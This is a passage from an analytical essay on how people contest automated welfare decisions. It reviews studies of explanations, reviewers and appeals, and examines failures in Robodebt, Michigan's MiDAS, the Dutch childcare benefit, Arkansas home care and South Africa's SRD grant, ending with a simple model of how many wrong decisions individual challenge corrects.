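The interviewees generally wanted a human reviewer. They doubted that an AI reviewer could change the result, and thought a person could deal with unclear situations and questions outside a standard list. They hoped for somebody who would listen and help find a solution. Many also expected the reviewer to be an expert in AI, but few benefits offices could provide such an expert for every objection.

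Many interviewees also wanted an independent third party, such as a watchdog with legal and technical knowledge. It could ask questions on a person's behalf and would know about similar cases. One participant wanted someone who was as well informed as the city but had not built the system.

These wishes are hard to satisfy together. An official in the department that sent the letter may be able to cancel the warning the same day but has colleagues to protect. An outsider has no such loyalty but may only be able to recommend a change. The interviews don't show which reviewer people would choose if they had to. They also didn't cover tribunals, because the researchers had defined contesting as a process inside the organisation.

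Participants agreed that correcting the system's mistakes should not be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time an objection would take. One proposed that the city call people before sending a warning, tell them why the system had flagged them, and discuss whether it was right. If the system was wrong, the reviewer would stop it from flagging them again. This resembles the proposed decisions that Kela sends to some students, but with a conversation instead of a deadline. The calls would reach people who never object, but the city would also have to call everyone the system had flagged correctly.

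Interviewees expected to deal with their own cases alone, but thought people could challenge the system itself more effectively as a group. People who compare letters, as Marta and her co-workers might, can notice that the system keeps making the same mistake.

### Tools for advisers

Some researchers have designed explanations for the people who help claimants. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors on an interface for understanding and challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. They studied what information the counsellors needed, turned those needs into requirements, and then designed and evaluated first rough and later more realistic versions of the interface.

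The counsellors gave priority to information about procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand, and sensitive to how a client might feel on reading them. Researchers can easily overlook those feelings in a laboratory. A claimant who learns that software has flagged her as a likely fraudster may be too frightened or ashamed to read the rest of the page, but a counsellor can choose how and when to tell her.

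Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could help counsellors identify grounds for an objection and talk to clients about the decision. Conversational explanations let the counsellors ask whatever they needed to know. The researchers also concluded that human intervention was still crucial, because a challenge involves the counsellor, the client and the agency.

The counsellors wanted to explore predictions, while the homeowners who knew little about AI saw no use for that kind of detail. This difference makes sense, because a counsellor can learn a tool once and use it on hundreds of cases, but Marta would have to learn it for a single refusal while worrying about her rent. A counsellor may also recognise a common payroll mistake, like the caseworkers in Huang and Grote's proposal.

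Advisers already do much of this work without special software. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people pursued free land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. People faced serious barriers when they tried to exercise their rights or contest decisions, and intermediaries such as lawyers and staff of non-governmental organisations helped them deal with these barriers. Because the study examined how people contest decisions in practice, it supports the use of advisers more than any particular interface.

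An adviser can't replace a good letter, though. Only Marta knows that the 600 was a one-off payment, and the adviser will ask about it only if one of them has noticed the 1,900. If she concludes from the letter that she is over the limit, she won't seek help, however good the adviser's software is. An agency that gave advisers an excellent tool but sent claimants vague letters would widen the gap between people with an adviser and those without.

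Schmude and colleagues mainly report what counsellors need and how an interface could support them. Their main findings do not include a comparison of how many wrong fraud flags counsellors found with and without the interface.

### Reasons make the same decision seem fairer

Experiments on attitudes have far more participants than these design studies, but the participants do even less. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to read three letters from public authorities. The letters concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

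The researchers also varied the reasons given. In the daycare case, every letter refused the mother a place. One version gave no reason and another said only that the authority had applied the "applicable regulations". A third described the general criteria for allocating places. The last two added information about her own case. One said she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away, and the other said the centres she had named had no free places.

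Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average across all three cases, compared with no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
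| Criteria and a counterfactual about the case | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause of the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When decisions came without reasons, people rated automated ones about 0.6 points lower than human ones. Reasons about the individual case reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. Henning and Langenbach point out that some legal systems, including Germany's, allow exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated. On this evidence, people miss reasons most when decisions are automated.

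The first row of the table is less encouraging, because a sentence saying that the authority had applied the regulations made the same decision seem fairer. That sentence tells the reader nothing, since an authority is supposed to apply the regulations anyway. In the university case, when an official had signed the letter, it scored higher than a description of the admission criteria and about as high as reasons specific to the student. The researchers suggest that the longer text in that case may have put people off, but the experiment couldn't separate length from the other differences between the cases.

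Even the best-rated reason gave the mother little to check. She learned that the centres she had named were full, but not which centres the authority had on file or how it had ranked her against other families. If a clerk had entered the wrong centre, the letter would have read the same and presumably earned the same rating.

The participants were not the applicants and could not know whether any of the decisions was wrong. They also rated how understandable the decision was, and these ratings were closely correlated with the fairness ratings. But a reader can feel that a letter is clear without being able to say what the authority did. Nobody tested comprehension, asked whether participants would appeal, or gave them an error to find.

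### Interactive explanations

In *From Explaining to Engaging*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025) tested whether a conversation about a decision helps people more than being given individual reasons. They surveyed 562 people online about an AI decision in a child welfare case. One version of the explanation was fixed, another let people reorder the factors behind the decision, and a third offered questions and answers.

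People's views of the decision's fairness and their willingness to see such a system adopted did not differ significantly between the versions. The explanation's content and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. A survey of this size could have missed a small benefit, but the result gives agencies no reason to expect a chat window to make a decision more popular.

It also doesn't contradict the counsellors, who liked being able to ask questions and had a use for the answers. A survey participant reading about somebody else's family has no pay slip to check and no suspicion to follow up, so the survey could hardly show the main benefit of asking questions. The ratings measured perceived fairness and willingness to adopt the system. To find out whether the conversation was useful, researchers would need to test whether people who could ask questions found more mistakes than people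 with the fixed text.

### Does a right of appeal reassure people?

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would prefer an AI or a public servant to decide welfare claims. People answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI would decide claims faster but wrongly reject more of them, a trade-off that agencies often face. The researchers varied how much faster it would be and how many more claims it would wrongly reject.

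In the first survey, 987 Americans would on average accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved. But people receiving welfare benefits rated the AI about 6 points lower than other people did. A survey of 1,462 people in Britain found a similar gap between people on Universal Credit, the main benefit for low-income households, and everyone else. British participants slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate.

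In the British survey, the researchers told some participants that claimants could seek redress if they felt their rejection was unfair. Participants believed this, but their preferences hardly changed. The estimated effect was about 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about the study, states that the information "slightly increased trust", but the published result for preferences doesn't support even a slight effect.

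The chance to appeal might not reassure a claimant, because an appeal takes effort and may fail, and she still has to pay rent while she waits. A claimant who depends on the money is better off with a system that makes fewer mistakes than with one that makes more and corrects some of them later.

In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants cared about accuracy about as much as other people did, but gave speed only about half as much weight. Agencies that promote automation as a way to shorten waiting times may therefore be offering claimants something they value less than other people do.

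Non-claimants also misjudge what claimants want. In the British survey, the researchers paid participants for accurately guessing the other group's answers. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct on average, while non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by about 4 points out of 100. Knowing a claimant, or having received other benefits in the past, did not clearly make their guesses more accurate. These differences are modest, but they are a good reason to test notices with people who receive benefits. A panel of the general public, like the one that rated the German letters, may approve of a letter that claimants dislike.

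*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the study, dates the first two surveys to February and September 2022. People have much more experience of AI now, so the overall level of acceptance may have changed. All three surveys measured preferences between ways of deciding claims. Participants did not have to interpret a notice or find an error, and the question about redress did not measure whether they intended to seek it.

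### Learning that a decision is hard to challenge

Bad news about appeals seems to affect people much more than good news. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), about 1,200 people in Britain read short descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others AI did it more efficiently. A third kind described the same advantages of AI but added that its decisions might be hard to challenge.

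Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt that they and the country were losing control over important decisions. The average was 4.14 when people did the work, about 4.5 when efficient AI did it, and 5.36 when participants were warned that the AI's decisions were hard to challenge. Most of the increase came with this warning. Warnings that officials couldn't assess the AI's decisions, or that the government would come to depend on it, had effects of about the same size.

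Efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but with any of the three warnings, trust fell below the level for human decision-making. In a pilot with 301 people, those who read that AI decisions were hard to challenge were less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state.

The British claimants and non-claimants barely reacted when researchers told them that redress existed, while these participants reacted strongly when they learned that it might not work. This may be because people take a right of appeal for granted, so they give an agency no credit for having one but are alarmed to find it missing. That is only a guess, since the two studies asked different questions. If it is right, an agency gains little by advertising its appeals process and could lose a lot of trust if news reports show that the process fails.

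Wuttke and colleagues measured participants' trust, feeling of control and support for using more AI. The participants had no decision to examine or appeal.

### Can a pleasing explanation discourage justified complaints?

The German experiment raises the possibility that a sentence without content, by making a refusal seem fairer, may persuade some people to accept a refusal that is wrong. Henning and Langenbach cite research in which people who see a procedure as fair are more likely to accept decisions and obey the law. Governments usually count this as a benefit, but it would harm someone in Marta's position.

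This chain of effects is plausible, but the experiment showed only that giving reasons raises fairness ratings. It did not test whether people who give higher ratings complain less, or whether the complaints they drop would have been justified.

In the interviews about holiday rentals, one participant assumed that a public authority would make sure its data were good, and the information sheet encouraged that belief by stating that the city had used good-quality data without biases. But the official-looking numbers did not pacify people. Most wanted better reasons, and the sheet gave some of them new objections. A fuller explanation may therefore lead to more complaints, including from people who would not otherwise have complained.

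In the German experiment, people rated individual reasons clearly higher overall than empty ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because individual reasons are also more likely to contain something a person can dispute. An agency that writes "Your employer reported 1,900 for March" may get both a better rating and a justified complaint from Marta. The danger is greatest when an agency tests several letters, finds that a vague one scores nearly as well as a specific one, and chooses the vague one because it is easier to produce.

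People who feel a decision is unfair still may not complain. The interviewees weighed the risks and benefits before deciding what to do, and someone who thinks the whole system is rigged may see no point in objecting, so making letters less pleasant would not solve the problem.

An agency therefore can't judge a letter by its ratings or by the number of complaints that follow. In a hypothetical example, an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and tries three different letters.

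| Letter | Complaints from the 100 wrongly refused | Complaints from the 900 rightly refused | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| A reassuring sentence | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| The figures used and their sources | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The reassuring sentence halves complaints, so a manager who wanted fewer would choose it, but it discourages people who are right as much as people who are wrong. As a result, 15 more people go without money they are owed. The third letter produces more complaints than the second but is much better, because it helps people see whether they are right. A useful letter should raise the first column and lower the second, much as a good reviewer changes wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone.

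None of the studies of citizens and advisers described here has a result of this kind among its main findings. Researchers could get one fairly easily by recruiting people who receive benefits and giving each an invented claim, with pay slips, a copy of the rules and one of several letters. Half of the refusals would contain a mistake such as Marta's. They would count how many people challenged the wrong refusals, how many challenged the correct ones, and how many could name the wrong figure. Some participants could work with a counsellor, which would show how much an adviser helps.

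Such a test would probably make every letter look better than it is, since participants are paid to read it and have the right pay slip in front of them. An agency could run a more realistic test by sending different versions of its letter to real claimants at random. It would then audit a random sample of the refusals, calling employers where necessary, and compare how many of the wrongly refused people had complained after each version. The agency would pay everyone the audit found had been wrongly refused, whether or not they had complained.

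## Why did review and appeal fail in large automated welfare systems?

Agencies have seldom audited their refusals in this way until a scandal forced them to. Five welfare systems made large numbers of wrong or unlawful decisions even though people could object to them: Robodebt in Australia, the Dutch childcare benefit, Michigan's unemployment fraud software, Arkansas's formula for home care, and South Africa's grant for adults with little or no income. In some of these systems, no official looked at the individual case, but in the Netherlands, officials who handled individual cases caused much of the harm themselves.

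### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the public inquiry that followed, the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging. The department paid benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

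Suppose a claimant, Priya, had no work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and honestly claimed benefits. She then found a job paying 2,000 dollars a fortnight and stopped claiming. She earned 26,000 dollars that year, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 200, the software would use that average to calculate an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or 5,200 in all, even though she owed nothing.

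The gap between Priya's two records was a fair reason to ask her about it, since some people hide work. But an average is reliable only for someone whose pay hardly changes, and many people on unemployment benefits move in and out of casual jobs.

Before Robodebt, an official would normally look into a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Under the scheme, Priya had to explain it herself on a website, if necessary using pay slips from several years earlier. The software averaged her income if she didn't reply. It could also do so if she confirmed the yearly total, which an honest person had good reason to do because it was correct. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The markers on vulnerable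 people's files that should have protected them had often lapsed.

This reversed the burden of proof. The law made benefits depend on income in each fortnight, and the department needed evidence of an overpayment before it could demand money back. Officials knew early on of a legal problem. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading.

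People who appealed could win, and Community Legal Centres Australia refers to numerous first-level decisions in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not generally publish decisions at that level. The Canberra Times reported the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where the cases would have become public, but it didn't. A public defeat could have ended the scheme. If Priya had appealed and won, the tribunal would have cancelled her 5,200 debt, but the next person would still have received the same kind of bill.

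In early 2019 a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department reduced it to zero before the court could rule. In a second case, which ended that November, the government conceded that a debt based on averages was unlawful. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* quotes a welfare organisation's figure of more than 400,000 people harmed, which may include people who received a bill but never paid.

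The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". Its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The scheme used no sophisticated model, and a calculator would have been enough to find the flaw in Priya's bill.

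### The same arithmetic in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but the consequence was harsher because it accused people of fraud. Government Technology reports that the agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases going back to 2007.

MiDAS compared what claimants had declared with what employers had reported. When the figures differed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The system treated silence as evidence of dishonesty, although most people who didn't answer may not have seen the questionnaire.

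The Northern Express describes one claimant, Martin, who had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She declared half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she had earned 200 dollars one week and 300 the next, for example, she would have declared 250 for both. The total was right, but the software detected a mismatch and classified it as fraud. Clearing her name took a year and a half, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the end.

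If the first letter had shown Martin the two sets of figures, she could have explained the difference in a sentence. The state auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to give accused people more widely adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Michigan later re-examined thousands of findings in two reviews, including findings against people who had not appealed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The first review covered findings that the computer had made alone, and its figures appear in Michigan Building Trades, a union newspaper. The second covered findings in which staff had taken some part, and its interim results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment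 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

The agency had not assigned cases to staff at random, so the comparison does not show that staff halved the error rate. For example, staff may have dealt mainly with people who had answered the questionnaire, and those cases would have contained more evidence. The agency also did not specify what "some level of staff involvement" meant, so it could have counted both an official who investigated a claim and one who clicked a button.

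In 72 per cent of the staff-involved cases that the agency reversed, it had spread the claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter. A person who earned 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned 500 dollars in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

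Without the averaging cases, reviewers would have reversed about 1,900 findings, or 13 per cent of the total. Most of the errors that remained after staff were involved therefore came from averaging, which was the agency's own method. An official who applied it correctly to every file would have made the same false accusations as the software.

In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. Reviewers corrected these cases by asking claimants for information and reading what they had sent, as a substantive review would have done from the start.

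A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent. The agency dropped the averaging cases unless an employer supplied week-by-week wages, and it said employers often did not. Some of the people it cleared may have hidden work that nobody could prove. But the agency was still wrong to accuse them of fraud without adequate evidence.

Tens of thousands of false accusations are well documented, but the total number of victims is less certain. University of Michigan (2024) states that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. However, the agency gives that figure for everyone involved in the roughly 50,000 cases under review, and it had already confirmed 7,582 findings by May 2017, so the evidence does not establish that all 40,000 were falsely accused.

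The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state agreed to broad reforms in 2017. According to the University of Michigan, the state's $20 million settlement for people who had lost money came nearly nine years after the harm.

### Dutch officials and the all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch tax authorities paid childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expected to earn and spend, and checked afterwards. From 2013 they used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

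This was human review, and in principle a fairly strong form of it, since officials could ask for documents and reach their own conclusions. But the software had already marked each family as suspicious before officials began, and the rules they applied turned small gaps in paperwork into enormous debts.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. In an invented case, a family received 10,000 euros in benefit and owed 1,500 euros towards the costs, but could prove that it had paid only 1,200. Under a proportionate approach, the family would have kept 80 per cent of the benefit and repaid 2,000 euros. For years, the authorities asked for all 10,000 euros back in such cases. If an official also decided that there had been intent or gross negligence, the parents could lose access to an affordable repayment plan.

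The risk model selected only some of these families. In one investigation of a childcare agency, officials treated about 300 families as suspects because they used the agency, and stopped their payments. When parents sent in documents, officials told them that something was missing without clearly saying what. Some parents who later asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages.

Parents could object to the tax authorities and then go to court. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years because it thought the law left no choice. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authorities could reduce a claim to a proportionate amount. The judges had been independent of the agency, with access to evidence and the power to set decisions aside, but this could not help families while the judges shared the agency's harsh reading of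 the law.

The national ombudsman called for compensation for one group of parents in 2017. Families, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the issue until a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020. The committee blamed the tax authorities, the legislature that had made the law so rigid, and the courts that had upheld it. The government resigned the following month.

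A right to human involvement would have done little for these parents because officials were already involved. A model that left out nationality might have selected families for investigation more fairly, but those families could still have lost a year's benefit over a few hundred euros.

### A formula for home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses lost discretion that had protected people. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled and older people wash, eat and get out of bed at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to recommend their hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm. Nurses still visited and asked a long list of questions, but the algorithm used some of the answers to sort people into about two dozen groups, and each person's group determined their hours.

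Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with most physical tasks, had received 56 hours of care a week. After the change she was due to receive 32, although her condition had not improved. Some other people gained hours. The nurse could see the person's needs but could not change the result, like the assessors who use Australia's aged-care tool. The nurse also could not explain the result.

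A person who appealed had to argue against a calculation she hadn't seen. She could describe how long it took to get her out of bed, but that didn't show whether an answer had put her in the wrong group, or which one. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas then used the court process to find out how the formula worked, and learned that the software did not match its design. The supplier had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, and the calculation mishandled diabetes. These were software errors, unlike the averaging in Australia and Michigan. Neither the nurses nor the people they assessed could have spotted the mistakes from the final number of hours.

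The system ended because a state court struck down the rule in 2018, not because of a coding error. The court ruled that the state had not properly informed and consulted the public before adopting the rule. It did not decide how many hours of care Dobbs needed. Arkansas could have fixed the code and kept the same formula, which would still have cut many people's care. It could also have consulted properly and adopted the same policy.

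### An appeal without new evidence in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic, and later opened it to those with a monthly income below 624 rand. The grant pays 370 rand a month. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. Automated checks search government databases for applicants' names and their bank accounts for incoming money.

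Sipho, an invented applicant, has no income. His neighbour has no bank account, so she asks her employer to pay her 700 rand into Sipho's account, and Sipho gives her the cash. He is then refused a grant because the bank check shows more than 624 rand coming in. The bank's record is accurate, but the deposit is wrongly treated as his income, just as the housing agency counted Marta's one-off 600 as regular pay.

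In *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) asked people who had failed the bank check about the money they had received. Fifty-one described money they were holding for somebody else, and 31 described pay for work. Many of the rest mentioned help from relatives or other occasional gifts. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case against the grant's rules. But the check could not distinguish between these payments even when the applicant was telling the truth.

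Sipho could appeal within 90 days to a tribunal whose members came from outside the grant agency. But under the regulations he "may not submit any evidence or information which was not provided" with his application. The application form had no place for a letter from his neighbour or her employer, so he could not submit one on appeal. According to Howson and colleagues, the appeal only repeated the automated bank and database checks. Those checks would find the same deposit, and he would lose again.

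At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, gave a different account. He said that rejected applicants learn the reason and can correct their details in the relevant database, after which the tribunal checks the databases again (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That could help a former student who is still listed for student aid, if the other agency updates its list in time. It would not help Sipho, because the bank has nothing to correct.

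Very few appeals succeed. The Citizen reported that officials had approved about 2 per cent of some 10 million appeals in a year, though the 112,000 approvals it mentions are only about 1 per cent. John Mokoele, the official in charge of these appeals, attributed the refusals to better checking and said, "Most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results." But the low success rate cannot show that the checks work, because appeals that repeat the original check will rarely succeed whether the refusals were right or wrong.

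In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Twala (2025) held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes Sipho's deposit. The judge also declared the automated bank and database checks and the online-only application unconstitutional. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The order removes the word "not" from the rule about new evidence, so Sipho could submit his neighbour's letter if the order takes effect.

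The government has serious arguments for some of its design. Van Eeden told the appeal court that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, and that officials could never do the work by hand. The Treasury's lawyer said that automated checks prevent fraud, and that the wider relief the campaigners wanted would cost an extra 93 to 109 billion rand. These arguments support keeping automatic checks for most claims, but they are much weaker as reasons to refuse to read a letter from someone the checks have rejected.

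The court's order has not settled the matter. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* on 25 November 2026 that the Supreme Court of Appeal had yet to give judgment. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant, which the government had extended to March 2028.

### Would a careful clerk have done better?

| System | What the software did | What staff did | What the person learned | What the person had to prove | What stopped it |
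|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged yearly income | Often nothing before the department raised a debt | That two records differed | Earnings in each fortnight, sometimes years later | A Federal Court case in 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Ranked applications by risk | Investigated families and reclaimed whole payments | Often not which document was missing | All the childcare costs and their own payments | Public pressure and a new court reading of the law in 2019 |
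| MiDAS | Matched wages and issued fraud findings | Nothing in many cases, some involvement in others | Often not the figures behind the accusation | That a mismatch was not fraud | Outside scrutiny and lawsuits, from 2015 |
| Arkansas home care | Turned answers into hours of care | Asked the questions but could not change the hours | The new hours, without an adequate reason | That a formula they had not seen was wrong | A state court in 2018 |
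| South African grant | Checked deposits and databases | Little or nothing before a refusal | A brief reason | Their case, without any new evidence | Nothing yet |

In these cases the software carried out instructions that were wrong, so the failures were in law and policy rather than in the software. A careful clerk following the same instructions by hand would still have divided Priya's income by 26 and sent her a bill for 5,200. A Dutch clerk would still have reclaimed the whole 10,000 euros, and a South African clerk would still have rejected Sipho for the 700 in his account.

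Arkansas is the clearest exception. A clerk applying the intended formula would have treated cerebral palsy correctly, so testing the software against worked examples could have caught that mistake. The Dutch risk model is a mixed case. Its designers chose to use nationality, which would have been discriminatory in a paper-based system too, but officials who received only a score could not see what it was based on.

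Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, makes the related point that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves. The title's reference to AI is a little misleading for the South African case, where the disputed bank check mostly compared an amount of money with a limit. Replacing that check with a more advanced model would not have let Sipho submit his letter.

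However, the clerk comparison leaves out scale. A clerk who had to write each Robodebt letter would have produced far fewer of them, and might have complained to a manager after several people turned up with pay slips. Software removed the work of making an accusation, but the person accused still needed hours or months to answer it. The governments involved also hoped to save or recover money, so a wrong debt or refusal did not look like a failure in their budgets. Twala found that the South African checks served to reduce the number of recipients. More than 18.3 million people met the income test, but the government had budgeted for only about 10.5 million, so it would have struggled to pay everyone who qualified if the checks had been accurate.

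### What a better explanation could have prevented

Better explanations would have helped most in Michigan. If the agency's letter had included her employer's weekly figures, Martin could have answered the accusation at once. If the agency had told other people in the letter that it had averaged their wages, they could have replied with the date they lost their jobs. The explanations would have helped only if people received the letter and somebody read their replies.

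If Robodebt's letters had said, "We have assumed that you earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight," Priya would have recognised the mistake immediately, and many people would probably have objected sooner. But she would still have had to find old pay slips to dispute a debt that the department had no right to claim without evidence. A clear explanation makes an unlawful demand easier to resist, but it doesn't help people who pay because they are frightened or trust the government.

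In Arkansas, a list of answers and the points or group each one led to might have exposed the coding error, especially to a lawyer comparing several clients, but it could not have restored hours that the correct formula took away. If Dutch officials had named the missing document, parents could have sent it, which might have saved families whose only problem was an incomplete file. Even with a clear explanation, a parent who had failed to pay 300 euros would still have owed 10,000.

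The Global Center on AI Governance argued before the South African appeal court that people seeking money to survive need individual reasons they can understand. Roberts quotes its lawyer, Lethogonolo Mokgoaroane, as saying that a bare online rejection falls below the constitutional minimum. Individual reasons would tell Sipho which deposit caused the refusal. Until the rule on evidence changes, though, he could do little with that knowledge except keep his neighbour's wages out of his account next month. This form of recourse would take away her only way of getting paid.

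### Why scandals are a poor sample

These five systems are well known because they went wrong on a large scale and the failures were proved. Lawyers brought court cases, and journalists or official inquiries obtained documents that claimants could not get. An agency whose staff corrected its wrong refusals would not have attracted a royal commission. The five systems therefore cannot show how often review and appeal fail in automated welfare systems generally.

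The bias may also run the other way, because there may be many similar failures that nobody has found. If a system wrongly refuses small sums to a few thousand people, lawyers may never take up their case, and people who don't know that software decided their claim are unlikely to complain about the software. Australians learned only after the Ombudsman investigated that an automated system had cancelled jobseekers' payments without the required consideration.

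Some of the figures from these cases also come from selected groups. Howson and colleagues found that about 76 per cent of their 900 respondents qualified for the South African grant in an average month, but they had deliberately recruited poor people who had missed at least one payment. The finding is strong evidence that many eligible people go without the grant, but it does not estimate the error rate among all applicants. Open Minds gives MiDAS a 92 per cent error rate because the state upheld only 8 per cent of fraud findings on appeal, but people with a good defence are more likely to appeal. The later file-by-file review is better evidence because it did not depend on who had complained.

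The cases disprove the general assurances that a right of appeal is enough to correct a faulty policy and that involving officials is a sufficient safeguard. Australia's tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department continued to use it. Michigan reversed almost half of the fraud findings made with staff involvement that it had re-examined by May 2017. To find out how common such failures are, researchers would have to choose a set of welfare systems before knowing how they had turned out, then check a random sample of decisions in each.

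## How many wrong decisions does individual challenge correct?

Once a wrong decision has got past the official, a correction usually depends on the person affected. She has to learn that she has a ground for challenge, act on it, and win. Some people drop out at each step, so the share of wrong decisions that someone eventually corrects is

g + (1 − g) × u × a × s

Here g is the share of wrong decisions that the review gate catches, and u is the share of people affected by the remaining wrong decisions who learn of a ground for challenge. Of those who learn of one, a is the share who challenge, and s is the share of challengers who succeed.

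Suppose, using invented values, that g is 0.2, u is 0.6, a is 0.25 and s is 0.6. If the software wrongly refuses 100 people like Marta, an official catches 20 of the errors. Of the other 80 people, 48 learn of a ground, 12 challenge and about 7 win. The two safeguards together correct about 27 of the 100 decisions, only about 7 of them through individual challenge.

| Change to the example | Wrong decisions corrected |
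|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Everyone learns of their ground (u = 1) | 32% |
| Every justified challenge succeeds (s = 1) | 32% |
| Both of these | 40% |
| Everyone who knows of a ground challenges (a = 1) | 49% |
| The review gate catches twice as many errors (g = 0.4) | 45% |

With these values, take-up has more room to improve than the other two steps of a challenge. Even with perfect letters and a perfect tribunal, 60 of the 100 people would get no correction because they would not bring a case. Better review would help more per point, although officials can only catch errors they can see. Raising g by 10 percentage points corrects about 9 more decisions in every 100, while the same rise in a corrects about 3.

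The formula leaves out people who challenge without knowing of a ground and win anyway, as well as corrections that spread from one case to others. *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), a final report from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes an agency-wide exercise that followed a single Supreme Court judgment of July 2019 and took until November 2025 to complete.

### Disability benefit in England and Wales

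Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a long-term disability or illness. In most cases, a health professional assesses the claimant and a case manager decides. Some refusals are automatic, such as when a claimant misses the deadline for returning a form.

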